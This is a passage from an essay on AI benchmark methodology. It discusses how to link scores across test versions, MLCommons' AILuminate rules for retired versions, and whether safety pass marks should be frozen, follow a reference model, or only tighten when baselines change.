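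The strongest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't literally true, and their results include exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The problem is worse for people. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most humans score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a test of expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can reproduce both patterns, so the post uses four skill scales.

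New benchmarks are particularly difficult to handle because few models do well on them at first. Ho and colleagues think this makes the index overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty. Developers usually move to a new benchmark because it is hard, so they have to translate their thresholds when the data are weakest.

The index covers capability, but the same formula could link safety tests, with C as a model's resistance to harmful requests and D as the difficulty of the prompts. A single number would probably describe safety less well than it describes capability. In OpenAI's April 2026 results, for instance, GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 on self-harm but less safe on violence. Linking the tests separately for each hazard would be more credible, but for every hazard it would need many models with scores on both versions of the test.

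### Declaring old results obsolete

MLCommons takes a stricter approach for AILuminate. Under its rules, as Ghosh and colleagues describe them, anyone who publishes a result from a retired version must prominently state that it is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". MLCommons allows new results from a retired version only for internal development, or in scientific papers that also report results from the newest version. The exception for papers is useful because it produces models with scores on both versions, which linking requires. A developer that breaks the rules can lose the right to use MLCommons' trademarks and face a permanent ban.

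The rule protects buyers from a company that advertises a good grade on an outdated test. It also makes a threshold unusable once MLCommons retires the version it is based on. If a hospital's contract required a grade of Good on version 1.0, no supplier could properly rely on such a grade after that version was retired. The hospital could write "the current version" instead, but MLCommons would then control how strict the contract was.

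AILuminate's relative grades need no translation when the test changes, because MLCommons can run the reference models on the new prompts and calculate the limits from their scores. This works only while the reference models are available, which is a strong argument for MLCommons' rule that they have relatively open weights. The fixed 0.1% limit for Excellent would still need translating.

### Freeze, follow or only tighten

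An organisation that replaces a baseline must also decide how to set the pass mark. It can keep the mark at its original level, let it move with the reference model's score, or allow it only to become stricter.

The three-model example shows how the policies differ. Suppose the original mark of 2.5% was set at 1.25 times the violation rate of reference model B. On the new test, with the models in the same order, that mark translates to 6.5%. The developer then replaces B with a newer reference model, which scores either 4% or 8% on that test.

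| Policy | Pass mark if the new reference scores 4% | Pass mark if it scores 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Follow the reference | 5% | 10% |
| Only tighten | 5% | 6.5% |

The best argument for freezing the mark is that a new test is no reason to accept a different level of risk. Freezing also keeps slow changes visible. Anterola and colleagues set their trend threshold for automated AI research at five times the past rate of progress, sustained for at least three months, and insist on measuring the past rate over a fixed period. If the rate of progress doubled every year, it would never reach five times the previous year's rate, but after three years it would be eight times the first year's rate. Their test case used Anthropic's rate of progress between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 16 index points a year, as the baseline. The rate for Claude Mythos Preview was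 about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline, which did not cross the threshold.

The standard should stay fixed even if the number changes. Keeping it fixed therefore depends on a good link between scores on the old test and scores on the new one, and the errors in these links add up over several changes of test.

A mark set relative to a reference model's score doesn't need a link between the old and new tests. If the developer re-ran B on the new test, the mark would be 1.25 × 5% = 6.25%, close to the translated 6.5%. This works even if the two versions rank the models differently. The reference and the model being tested are scored on the same prompts by the same judge, so errors from old tests don't accumulate. The weakness is that changing the reference can change the mark. In the table, a less safe reference raises it to 10%, and the developer may have chosen that reference.

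Developers often decide when to re-baseline, which reference to use and how to link the scores. The case for a mark that can only tighten is that developers would then gain nothing by picking the most lenient combination.

But a mark that can only get stricter also turns chance errors into stricter standards. Suppose each change of test makes the translated mark 10% too strict or 10% too lenient, with equal probability. If the organisation accepts both kinds of error, they roughly cancel. If it accepts only the strict ones, it will accept about five over ten changes, and the mark will fall to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its proper level, even though nobody decided to make the standard 41% stricter.

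Deliberately tightening a threshold can be arbitrary too. Epstein raised AusClinBench's pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing the results of release 1.2. He argued on clinical grounds that one wrong answer in ten is too many for decisions about vaccines or subsidies. He also disclosed that the change made it easier to conclude that models fail, and that this conclusion would keep his project going. The change made no difference in this case because the leading model's result was undecided under either mark.

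For decisions about releasing a model, freezing the standard is the best default, because the other two policies can change how much risk is acceptable without anyone deciding to change it. An organisation can still adopt a stricter standard, preferably before it sees the scores. If the old and new tests rank models differently, the old standard can't be carried over, and the organisation should openly set a new threshold instead of presenting it as equivalent to the old one.
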